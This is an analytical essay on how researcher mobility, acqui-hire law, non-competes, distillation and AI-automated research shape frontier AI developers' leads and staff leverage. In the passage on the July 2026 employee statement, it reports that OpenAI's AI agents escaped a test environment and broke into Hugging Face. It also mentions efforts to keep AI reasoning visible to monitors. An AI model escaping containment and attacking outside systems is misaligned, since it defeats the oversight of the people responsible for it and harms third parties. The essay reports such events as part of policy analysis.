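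CMA review may still do little to slow the return of talent to large companies. The review tests how much competition a deal would remove, so a deal for a start-up that is not yet a serious competitor will usually pass, and a large company could absorb many such teams one after another.

American law is less clear about whether hiring a team counts as an acquisition. The Clayton Act prohibits buying shares or assets where this may substantially lessen competition, and companies must notify the authorities in advance of most deals worth more than $133.9 million, according to Mondaq's *US Antitrust Regulators Concerned With “acqui-hiring” In The Tech Sector*. Employees are not obviously assets, but David Wong argues in the Yale Law Journal that human capital should count as an asset. Officials at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began looking at the question in early 2026. One commissioner,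 Mark Meador, raised the concern that companies might hire people simply to keep them away from rivals, according to Mondaq's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions In Tech Industry*. The start-up would then lose their know-how without anyone using it to build better models.

Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the Justice Department was examining Google's deal with Character.AI. The department is also investigating Nvidia's $20 billion arrangement with Groq, a designer of AI chips. *US regulators are investigating Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq*, in The Indian Express, cites unnamed sources who say the department could fine Nvidia but would probably not reverse the deal. If the offence were failing to notify regulators, the maximum penalty would be a little over $50,000 a day, or about $19 million for a full year. That is roughly a thousandth of what Nvidia paid.

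A private lawsuit could make these deals more expensive than a fine would. Two former Groq engineers claim that Nvidia hired almost all of the company's engineers, as many as 200, and that Groq's board let ordinary shareholders lose out. Antena 3's *Nvidia, în centrul unui proces* reports that $3 billion of the $20 billion went into a bonus fund of Nvidia shares for some of the engineers who moved. Groq says the claim is unfounded. If the engineers won, companies might have to pay everyone who owned shares in a start-up, including people they did not want to hire.

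Stricter rules would also discourage some of the moves that spread talent. Nvidia's spokesman defended the Groq deal as a reward for entrepreneurs, and the prospect of such a payout probably does persuade some researchers to leave a large developer.

### Non-competes and trade secrets

Most American frontier developers are based in California, where section 16600 of the Business and Professions Code voids nearly all employee non-competes. Since 2024 this has explicitly included agreements signed in other states. A researcher at OpenAI can resign and start at Anthropic the following week.

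The United States has no national ban on non-competes. The FTC adopted a ban on most of them in April 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck it down that August, and the FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025. A 2025 Florida law lets employers hold some highly paid staff to non-competes for up to four years. British courts enforce non-competes that go no further than an employer reasonably needs, which explains the delay to John Jumper's move to Anthropic. Chinese law allows non-competes of up to two years if the former employer pays compensation.

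In the earlier example, a 12-month non-compete would raise the time B needs from nine months to 21. A could achieve the same delay by telling only 30 people about its finding instead of 120. Most specific results would be out of date by the time the non-compete ended, though B would still benefit from the new employee's judgement. A non-compete also delays people who want to found a company, and their investors may not wait.

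Competition law limits the agreements employers can make with each other. In 2010 the Justice Department made Apple, Google, Intel and three other companies end agreements not to approach one another's employees. A similar agreement between frontier developers would slow the spread of know-how even in California.

Trade-secret law applies everywhere in the United States. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue over valuable information that it took reasonable steps to keep secret, but a judge cannot stop someone from taking a job merely because of what they know. The law protects code, data and documents well but hardly protects general skill. Knowledge of which experiments failed can qualify as a trade secret, but an employer would find it very hard to prove that a former researcher avoided a dead end because she remembered it.

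In the best-known case, Anthony Levandowski downloaded thousands of documents from Google's self-driving car project before he left, and his start-up soon became part of Uber. Uber settled in 2018 for shares then worth about $245 million. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI engineers to obtain secrets. A federal judge dismissed the first version of the complaint in February 2026 because it described misconduct by departing employees but not by OpenAI itself, and allowed xAI to file a new one. A developer that hires a rival's staff and tells them to bring no files therefore runs a fairly low legal risk. The developer may still keep the new hires off similar projects for a while, which slows the transfer of knowledge a little.

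### Learning without hiring

A rival can also learn from what a leader publishes. OpenAI, for example, built its early language models on Google's published Transformer design. But Vipra and Korinek report that after ChatGPT's release, Google began to hold back papers until it had turned the research into products, and that OpenAI withheld the size and design of GPT-4. As developers publish less, rivals have more need to hire people who know the unpublished details.

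But partial information can be enough for a good imitation. DeepMind had released only broad details of AlphaFold 2 when a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. According to Epoch AI, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, against about 90% for AlphaFold 2. The gap may roughly indicate how much the unpublished details improved accuracy.

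Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so rivals can study its design, adapt it or build products on it. They learn much less about the experiments that led to it. The largest developers can learn from these models as easily as small developers can, so open-weight models do not always narrow the gap between them.

Training on a leader's answers, loosely called distillation, helps followers much more than leaders. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens (words and word fragments), to transfer much of its R1 model's reasoning ability to smaller models. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. The method works less well on smaller models. R1 answered 71.5% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. Of the models trained on its answers, one with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5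 billion scored 33.8%.

Vipra and Korinek were sceptical of distillation in 2023, because early imitations matched the leading models on general questions but lacked their breadth. Epoch AI now thinks distillation could reduce the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, though probably not ten. It also doubts that hiring and other ways of copying methods could make up for a tenfold gap in compute, partly because they help the leader too.

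### How much of the catching-up comes from people moving

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones roughly indicates how far a follower can get without hiring many people from the leaders. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI counted back to the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

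Four months is probably too low, because it counts an open model as having caught up when the difference could plausibly be due to chance. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. According to *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, the gap may be almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. Leading developers also keep some of their best models to themselves.

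The gap may have narrowed again since May. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two newer Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's revenue growth.

Chinese developers make most of the strongest open models. They have much less compute than OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind and, judging by the careers of DeepSeek's contributors, seem to have hired few people directly from those companies. Yet they stay perhaps four to eight months behind them, so they must be catching up mostly through publications, distillation and their own research.

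American developers exchange staff constantly, and the gaps between them are much smaller. In late April 2026 the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155 and 159 on Epoch AI's index, and the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored 152. At OpenAI's recent pace of about a point a month, the weakest American developer was about four months behind the strongest, and Moonshot was nearly eight months behind. Staff moves could explain at most part of the difference between those two gaps, because the American developers also had far more compute than Moonshot. The estimate is very rough, since the margins of error on individual scores are several points wide.

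It may also understate the effect of mobility. A former OpenAI employee can bring a finding to Anthropic, and Chinese developers can learn from it through Anthropic's products without hiring anyone. If American researchers stopped changing employers, trailing developers everywhere might fall further behind.

Hiring from the leading developer would become much more important if it stopped releasing its best models. Rivals would have much less to copy, but people who had worked on those models could still take their know-how to a new employer, and in California they could do so at once. The leading developer could respond by telling fewer employees how the models work or by paying them more to stay, and either would be easier if it needed fewer researchers.

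## Researchers as a check on their own employers

A researcher who can take her know-how to a rival can threaten to do so unless her employer changes course. If enough colleagues join her, a chief executive who wants to misuse the company's lead in AI must either get their consent or hide the plan from them.

### Where the leverage comes from

Most companies can replace staff who refuse a task, speak out or threaten to leave. AI developers find this much harder because so few people can do the work, according to Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI. A technologist once told its author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a leading model. More people know how now, but Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition in 2025 still pushed pay packages for the most sought-after researchers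 into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that AI chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep their best people.

Staff can only object to what they know about. Suppose A's leaders plan something that most researchers would find unacceptable, and each researcher who knows of it has a 2% chance of telling the outside world. If 120 people know and decide independently, the chance that at least one of them talks is about 91%. If only 30 know, it is about 45%. The secrecy that kept A's research finding from B for longer would therefore also make A's staff a weaker check on its leaders.

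One person can expose a plan, but it usually takes many people to refuse or bargain effectively. According to the Brookings commentary, a single employee probably could not stop the release of a risky model. Enough people have to agree on what they want, and each has to expect the others to act too.

Researchers also need somewhere acceptable to go. Axios reports that top researchers compare employers on pay, computing power, prospects of leading the field, and whether the leadership will use its power responsibly. A researcher who dislikes one employer's military contracts may find a rival without them, but one who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast has a harder choice, since every frontier employer is in the same race. New laboratories such as Safe Superintelligence promise to put safety first, but most of them offer far less computing power.

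### More employers but fewer allies

Having more frontier employers makes researchers' threats to leave more credible and more damaging. With four rivals hiring, researchers who leave A can continue frontier research, which they would have to give up if A were the only frontier developer. Each departure also harms A more because it strengthens a competitor.

But spreading people out can leave too few at any one developer to bargain with it. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 researchers at the five developers would resign over safety, and a developer gives in once a fifth of its researchers threaten to leave. That takes 120 people at A and 20 at each of the others. If the 60 are spread in proportion to staff, they make up 6% of the researchers at each developer, which is too few to succeed at any of them. If 20 worked at each of B, C and D, they could succeed at all three. They could not succeed at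 A, the developer most likely to gain a dominant advantage, even if all 60 worked there.

Departures can make the problem worse. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's conduct are often the first to leave, which removes its most forceful critics. Anthropic's founders, for example, could no longer object from inside OpenAI once they left to start their own company.

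Having several developers also makes it harder for staff to prevent a particular use of AI. Suppose a government wants something that any of five developers could provide, and the staff of each have an even chance of blocking it. If these chances are independent, all five will refuse only about 3% of the time, whereas the staff of a single developer with a monopoly would block the request half the time. Having more employers can therefore reduce researchers' power over what the industry does, even as it increases their power over their own company.

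### Google and the Pentagon

In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. They wanted Google to cancel its contract and promise never to build technology for war. Roughly a dozen people resigned. Google let the contract lapse in 2019 and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, though they still allowed other military work.

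The staff got most of what they wanted from Google, but they did not stop Maven. Lovely points out in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that the data company Palantir took over the work. Google's promise lasted about seven years, until early 2025, when the company dropped the section of its principles that excluded applications likely to cause harm. Google had also become less tolerant of protest by then, and in 2024 it fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government.

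A larger dispute followed in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without guarantees against domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter in support within days. More than 1,000 had later signed. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the signatories believed officials were playing the companies off against each other, and that this could work only if staff did not know where their counterparts stood.

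Knowing where the others stood was not enough to prevent agreements with the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI reached its own within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks. Google later agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI in classified work for any lawful purpose, even though more than 600 employees had asked its chief executive to refuse. DeepMind's British staff voted to join a union at about the same time. Some of them are considering "research strikes", withholding important improvements to Gemini while still making minor ones to avoid detection.

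Maven was a small contract, and Google faced little competition in AI at the time. By 2026 it had close rivals that were willing to sign, so refusing would have hurt it more and achieved less. This is only one company, but the contrast fits the arithmetic above.

### The OpenAI board crisis

OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Victor and Efrati report in *Three Senior OpenAI Researchers Resign as Crisis Deepens* that three senior researchers resigned that night. They included Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, and Aleksander Madry, who led a team that assessed potential risks from AI. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft had offered all of them jobs. Altman returned within five days, with a largely new board.

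The staff had leverage because everyone knew what had happened, nearly everyone agreed, and a company with plenty of money and chips was ready to hire them together. They got almost everything they asked for, which makes this the clearest demonstration of researchers' power at a frontier developer.

The OpenAI episode is much less encouraging as evidence that staff restrain their leaders. The board had formal authority over Altman, the chief executive, and the staff overruled it on his behalf. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the board lost three members who had focused on the safety of highly capable AI. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, reportedly played a key role in removing Altman but later supported his return. Concentration of power within OpenAI probably rose, because Altman returned after the only body that could dismiss him had tried to do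 so. Someone who distrusted the board could still see the episode as a success for democratic control.

Many employees also had a financial interest in the outcome, because they stood to make a great deal of money from a share sale that OpenAI had been preparing at a valuation of about $86 billion. Nobody can tell how many signed out of loyalty, how many for the money, and how many because their colleagues had. If they had left as threatened, most of a leading developer's staff would have joined one of the world's largest companies. An alternative employer can therefore strengthen employees' leverage without making talent more dispersed.

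### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published a short statement asking the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools that would make a coordinated slowdown possible. They were not yet asking anyone to slow down. They argued that companies could not build these tools alone because each was under intense pressure not to fall behind. thezvi reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and counts 1,224 signatories a day later, including Pachocki, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

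The support was uneven, judging by an early count that used LinkedIn to estimate each company's staff.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

LinkedIn may overstate OpenAI's staff, which numbered 4,500 in March. If OpenAI had reached its planned 8,000 by July, the share would be 4.4%. The proportion was certainly higher among senior researchers. xAI was notably absent.

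Even a mild request made some people cautious. Of the 1,134 signatories in a copy of the list from the day of publication (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), 267, almost a quarter, withheld their names. The mild wording was also a compromise to gain broad agreement. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from advanced AI, complained that the wording played down the danger. thezvi would also have gone further, but thought a blunter text would have attracted fewer people.

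OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the idea. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman also said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. It is hard to credit staff with the endorsements or with Altman's remark. Amodei had signed the statement himself, so Anthropic's employees were not pressuring an unwilling employer. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman said the incident had shaken him.

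The government has so far offered something different. In December 2026 it met companies that had signed a voluntary accord, and the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditors might help by giving staff somebody to talk to. But the commitments cover each company's own models and would not let anyone slow the whole frontier, which was the point of the statement.

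### Influence and dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers seem to have had more success in influencing their company's politics. Greg Brockman, its president, and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a group that opposes tight restrictions on AI, and had pledged as much again. Some researchers criticised the group openly, and Brockman dropped the second donation. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal messages about the dispute. The victory was partial, because the group kept the first $25 million. It is spending millions on at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

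Employees also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. OpenAI attributes its positions to what it sees in its own technology, and other people close to the companies point to public hostility and safety incidents. Staff pressure was probably one cause among several. A source close to the Trump administration, who had no obvious reason to flatter researchers, also thought they had influence, complaining to Curi that they had "neutered" OpenAI.

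On 1 October 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had argued for keeping AI systems' reasoning visible to human monitors and giving outside evaluators more access, and had warned colleagues about new model designs that might be more capable but harder to understand. OpenAI suspected them of leaking information about its designs to an outside safety researcher. A week before firing them, its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set messages to disappear, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

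OpenAI and the researchers it fired disagree about the reason. Korbak says he was told only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, although he was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni denies leaking anything. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says the researchers clearly violated its rules on sensitive information and that the breach of trust was larger than they had described. It denies firing them for raising concerns. Outsiders cannot settle the question without the evidence from the internal investigation.

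The firings may affect other employees regardless of who is right. Wang told former colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Staff who can't tell which conversations are allowed will probably have fewer of them. OpenAI is still doing some of what the three wanted, and has tried out embedding researchers from METR and another non-profit. However, METR said OpenAI had removed some findings from what METR could share.

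### Should safety-minded researchers gather at one developer?

Many of them already work at Anthropic, which accounted for half the signatories in the table above but only about a fifth of the employees.

Researchers at Anthropic have more influence there than they would as isolated critics. Curi reports that they complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. When one of them, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September 2026 and publicly attacked Anthropic's safety practices, several colleagues endorsed his concerns while still employed there. Endorsing such criticism takes less courage when many colleagues agree. Safety research may also go better when researchers share an office, ample compute and access to unreleased models.

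In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained that he was joining the company to help shape Claude's character. He did not think that Anthropic or any other developer had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, but judged that he could do enough good there to justify helping such a company. Coxon also worked at Anthropic and had similar fears, but came to the opposite conclusion. Singh reports that Coxon told WIRED that competition made it harder for developers to put safety first, and called for coordination between companies and governments.

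Every safety-minded researcher who leaves OpenAI or xAI for Anthropic makes it a little less likely that somebody at the company they left will notice a dangerous plan and object.

A movement concentrated at one developer also depends on that developer's conduct. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, describes a federal bill that Anthropic drafted and circulated privately. Only the Commerce Secretary could have sought an order to halt the training of a dangerous model, only from one court in Washington, and each order would have lapsed after 45 days. The bill would also have stopped states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports. Wiblin understands why Anthropic would not want to give broad powers to an administration that had been hostile to it, but thinks the draft would have left the company largely free to decide when to stop. Because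 Anthropic promoted the bill privately, even its staff had little opportunity to object. The company promised to rewrite the section on state law after heavy public criticism, so outsiders seem to have had more influence in this case than the hundreds of concerned people inside.

Conscientious researchers who want to bargain with their employer have reason to gather at one developer, since bargaining requires numbers. Once a developer has several hundred of them, though, one more adds little to their collective voice, while the same person might be one of very few at another developer. For lock-in, having that person at the other developer seems more important to me. A plan to seize power would probably be secret, and the developer best placed to carry it out might not be the one with the most conscientious staff. The argument for spreading out is weaker if an isolated critic has no access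 to anything important or soon loses the job.

### Money, secrecy and replacement

Researchers who own shares in their employer have a reason to keep quiet, because their wealth falls if the company loses a contract or delays a model. DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017, partly because they worried about how Google would use their inventions. According to Lovely, Google raised pay and share awards for the founders and their staff, and they stayed. Google had agreed to an independent ethics board when it bought DeepMind, but the board met only once. The most sought-after researchers now often negotiate favourable schedules for receiving their shares, so they should lose less money by leaving.

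Confidentiality rules limit what researchers can tell outsiders. OpenAI used to tell departing employees that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. It abandoned the practice after Vox reported it in May 2024. Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about risks. California's Senate Bill 53 now protects some safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company. It doesn't protect them when they talk to a private evaluator such as METR.

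Developers also have commercial reasons to limit what their own staff know. Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access much like that of its own employees, but excluded its models' designs because they might leak. An outside evaluator that could not see new designs would have trouble assessing the concern that Korbak and his colleagues raised about them. In the example of developer C, where the chief executive alone controls the newest model, most researchers might never learn how he used it.

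Replacement is slower but may do the most lasting damage to the check. Executives still decide who gets compute, and when critics resign, the company can hire people who object less. It can also break up groups that might organise. OpenAI disbanded the seven-person team that promoted its stated aim of benefiting all of humanity and moved the members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. That may have been an ordinary reorganisation, but it left no single group with the task. For now, replacing many leading researchers at once would delay a developer by months it can hardly spare. Lovely urges researchers to use their leverage soon, because he expects it to disappear once AI systems can do their work.

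## What changes when AI systems do the research

If an AI system could do a leading researcher's job, a developer could expand its research by running more copies of the system instead of hiring people. The developers with the most chips could then have the largest research workforces, regardless of where human researchers worked. Spreading human researchers across organisations would do much less to keep any one developer's lead small, and staff would lose much of their power to restrain their employers.

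### Adding AI labour to the formula

Whitfill and Wu extend their production function to this case by changing what counts as labour. They suppose that an AI system appears which can replace a human researcher perfectly. A developer's effective labour is then:

L = H + (Q × I) / c

- H is the number of human researchers.
- I is inference compute, the computing power that runs trained models, as distinct from the power that trains them.
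- c is the compute that one AI researcher needs.
- Q is algorithm quality, as before. Better algorithms add researchers directly, because the same chips can run more copies.

After 400 researchers have left A, each of the five developers has 20 units of human talent, but A has 60 units of compute and each rival has 10. The example assumes that their algorithms are equally good and that they all devote the same share of their chips to running AI researchers. The table shows what happens when a unit of compute supplies 0, 1 or 10 units of AI labour. The last column again uses equal weights for compute and labour and an elasticity of 1, and assumes that every developer triples its inputs each year.

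| AI labour per unit of compute | A's labour | Each rival's labour | Ratio | A's lead in algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 10 months |
| 1 | 80 | 30 | 2.7 | 15 months |
| 10 | 620 | 120 | 5.2 | 19 months |

With still more AI labour, the ratio approaches 6, the ratio of compute, and A's lead approaches 20 months, the same as before anyone left. Spreading researchers therefore shortens A's lead by about ten months without AI labour, but by less than one month with plenty of it.

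The effect of the departures disappears even sooner if chips and researchers are perfect complements. A then needs only two-thirds of a unit of AI labour per unit of compute to use all its chips again. Its research effort returns to six times a rival's, because the rivals already had more staff than their chips could support.

A's advantage could also exceed its share of compute. If its algorithms were twice as efficient as everyone else's, each of its chips would run twice as many AI researchers, and the ratio would approach 12.

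### How much of the work AI systems do now

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI identifies a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without human help). At AL4, AI "leads" by completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. In more than 90% of the work, Claude did at least large portions of the task under close human direction. It did not reach AL5 in any of the work Anthropic measured.

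Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages and sorted them into 378 detailed categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each kind was. It's hard to judge how reliable these ratings are because Anthropic published only the totals. Anthropic plans to embed several outside evaluators in the company, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, and they might eventually check the ratings.

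The index could even be too low. Anthropic weighted each category by the staff time spent on it, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. A task that Claude did almost alone would take little staff time and so get little weight.

OpenAI said in its September post *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

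OpenAI had also said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. Because a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, but the figure doesn't show how large it is now.

These measures also don't show how much AI speeds up progress. Anthropic researchers surveyed in spring 2026 estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues think Anthropic's figure is very likely too high. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace would take about ten times the gain it had observed.

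*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes that last estimate. It suggests that progress would double if researchers worked about five times faster. A true fourfold gain should then have nearly doubled Anthropic's pace of progress, but according to Anthropic this had not happened. Either staff overestimate how much Claude helps them, or something other than their labour limits progress.

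Tests of AI-run research give mixed results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems could reproduce the results of published papers about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost mastered that test fifteen months later. But the systems received each paper's code and data, so they did not have to decide what was worth studying.

Cunningham and colleagues collect several harder tests:

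- Models generally beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complex debugging.
- Trehan and Chopra examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses both in research judgement and in carrying out the work.
- In Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, its best model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models it released in 2025.

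Progress also seems to be fastest where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. The fourth, which gave models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. AI may therefore replace an engineer who makes code run faster well before it replaces a scientist who decides which new design to pursue.

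### The tasks left to people

In Whitfill and Wu's equation, enough copies of an ordinary AI researcher can match any human. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research organisation, finds this implausible. He points out that under the same equation, enough first-year computer science students would together be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

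In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of AI progress. Capability, α, is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a unit of compute gets done on those tasks. Research needs every kind of task, so the ones that only people can do eventually hold everything else back. However much AI labour a developer has, its research capacity cannot exceed:

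H × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − τ))

Here τ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. If AI can do half of all tasks, unlimited AI labour lets the human staff do about 6 times as much as they could alone. If AI can do 90% of tasks, they can do about 370 times as much.

This ceiling is proportional to the number of human researchers, and extra chips don't raise it, which changes the five-developer example a great deal. The next table gives A's research capacity as a multiple of a rival's after talent has spread evenly. Like Tadepalli's model, it leaves out the compute for experiments.

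| AI labour per unit of compute | AI can do every task | AI can do 90% | AI can do half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 |

If the 400 researchers had stayed at A, every figure would be 6. When AI can do every task, adding AI labour brings A back towards that advantage. When AI can do only half the tasks, adding AI labour eventually makes the developers more equal, because they all approach the same limit, set by their equal human staffs. So the distribution of human talent could matter a great deal even if AI systems did most of the work, as long as people still had to do the rest.

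### Why top researchers may first become more valuable

A researcher who does tasks that AI can't do makes all of a developer's AI labour more useful. If AI could do 90% of research tasks and was adding nearly as much as it could, losing one researcher would reduce a developer's research output by about 370 times as much as it would without AI. Developers would then have good reason to compete even harder for researchers than they do today.

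Choosing what to investigate will probably be among the last research tasks left to humans. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball imagines a developer with 1,000 researchers and engineers, of whom 800 look for efficiency gains within current methods and 200 look for new approaches. AI could quickly multiply the work of the 800, but this might achieve little if they were already finding most of the gains. The 200 could use AI to test far more ideas, but models rarely come up with great ideas of their own. Someone also has to decide which ideas get compute, and Ball expects the office politics behind such decisions to be much harder to automate than coding.

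*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in Interconnects, reaches a similar conclusion by considering how many AI agents one person can direct. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some people could manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks every day. Similar models also tend to try similar solutions, so each extra agent adds less. Lambert expects the final bottleneck to be the intuition of the best few researchers, along with the time experiments take.

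Some of the work left for people needs care more than brilliance. By June 2026 Claude was writing so much code at Anthropic that human review had become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how fast the whole job can go. If people must still do a tenth of the work at their old pace, the job can go at most ten times faster. Many competent engineers can review code, so for a while an AI developer might need them as much as it needs its most talented staff.

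Developers may also need fewer people. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes Anthropic's middle scenario, in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. If A needed only 60 researchers instead of 600, it could pay each of them ten times as much from the same budget, which would make them harder to hire away. But a rival with enough chips would also need to hire only a few of them to catch up.

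### Would a small lead grow?

The leading developers' best models had similar Arena scores in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI. The feedback loop between better internal models and faster research could still turn a small lead into a large one.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong this feedback must be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. In their calibration, one point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index corresponds to an improvement in algorithms of about 15%. They also estimate that algorithms improve about as fast as research effort grows. Each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15% to offset the extra research effort that the next one requires.

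The gain so far seems smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If staff went from no benefit to a fourfold gain over those 16 points, productivity rose by 9% per point. If the gain was twofold, the highest figure in METR's survey, the rise was only about 4% per point. But each new model probably helps more than the last, so these averages may understate the current effect. In a note published by METR, two of the nine economists write that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

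Tadepalli's results are even less settled. In his model, an acceleration with fixed staff and chips lasts only if each doubling of cumulative research at least doubles both AI efficiency and the ceiling that human-only tasks impose. Raising the ceiling alone is not enough, because it only spreads the same chips over more tasks.

He estimates 1.07 doublings for efficiency (range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for the ceiling (range 0.60 to 8.22). Both requirements held in 49% of his simulations, but he warns against reading this as a probability because the data are poor. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and a shortage of it could stop the acceleration. In Whitfill and Wu's version, if labour and compute are complements, an explosion requires discoveries to make further percentage gains easier, which they find fairly implausible.

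If AI systems sped up research, a lead of a given number of months would cover more progress, even if the lead grew no longer. Suppose developer B follows developer A's path four months behind, and both speed up from one point of progress a month to five. The gap between them grows from four points to 20. With the larger gap, A could have a hacking tool that no rival can defend against, instead of one that is only useful.

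The gap could also widen with each generation if the leader's improvements helped only the leader. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this kind of feedback with a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. If each generation passed on 60% of an advantage, a 10% advantage would shrink to less than 1% after five generations. If each generation multiplied the advantage by 1.2, it would grow to about 25%. The reproduction number can pass the critical value of 1 before any acceleration is visible, so rivals and governments might notice too late.

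Limits on parallel work could keep the gaps between developers smaller. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test improvements in sequence. Some steps in AI experiments also have to wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating each other's work.

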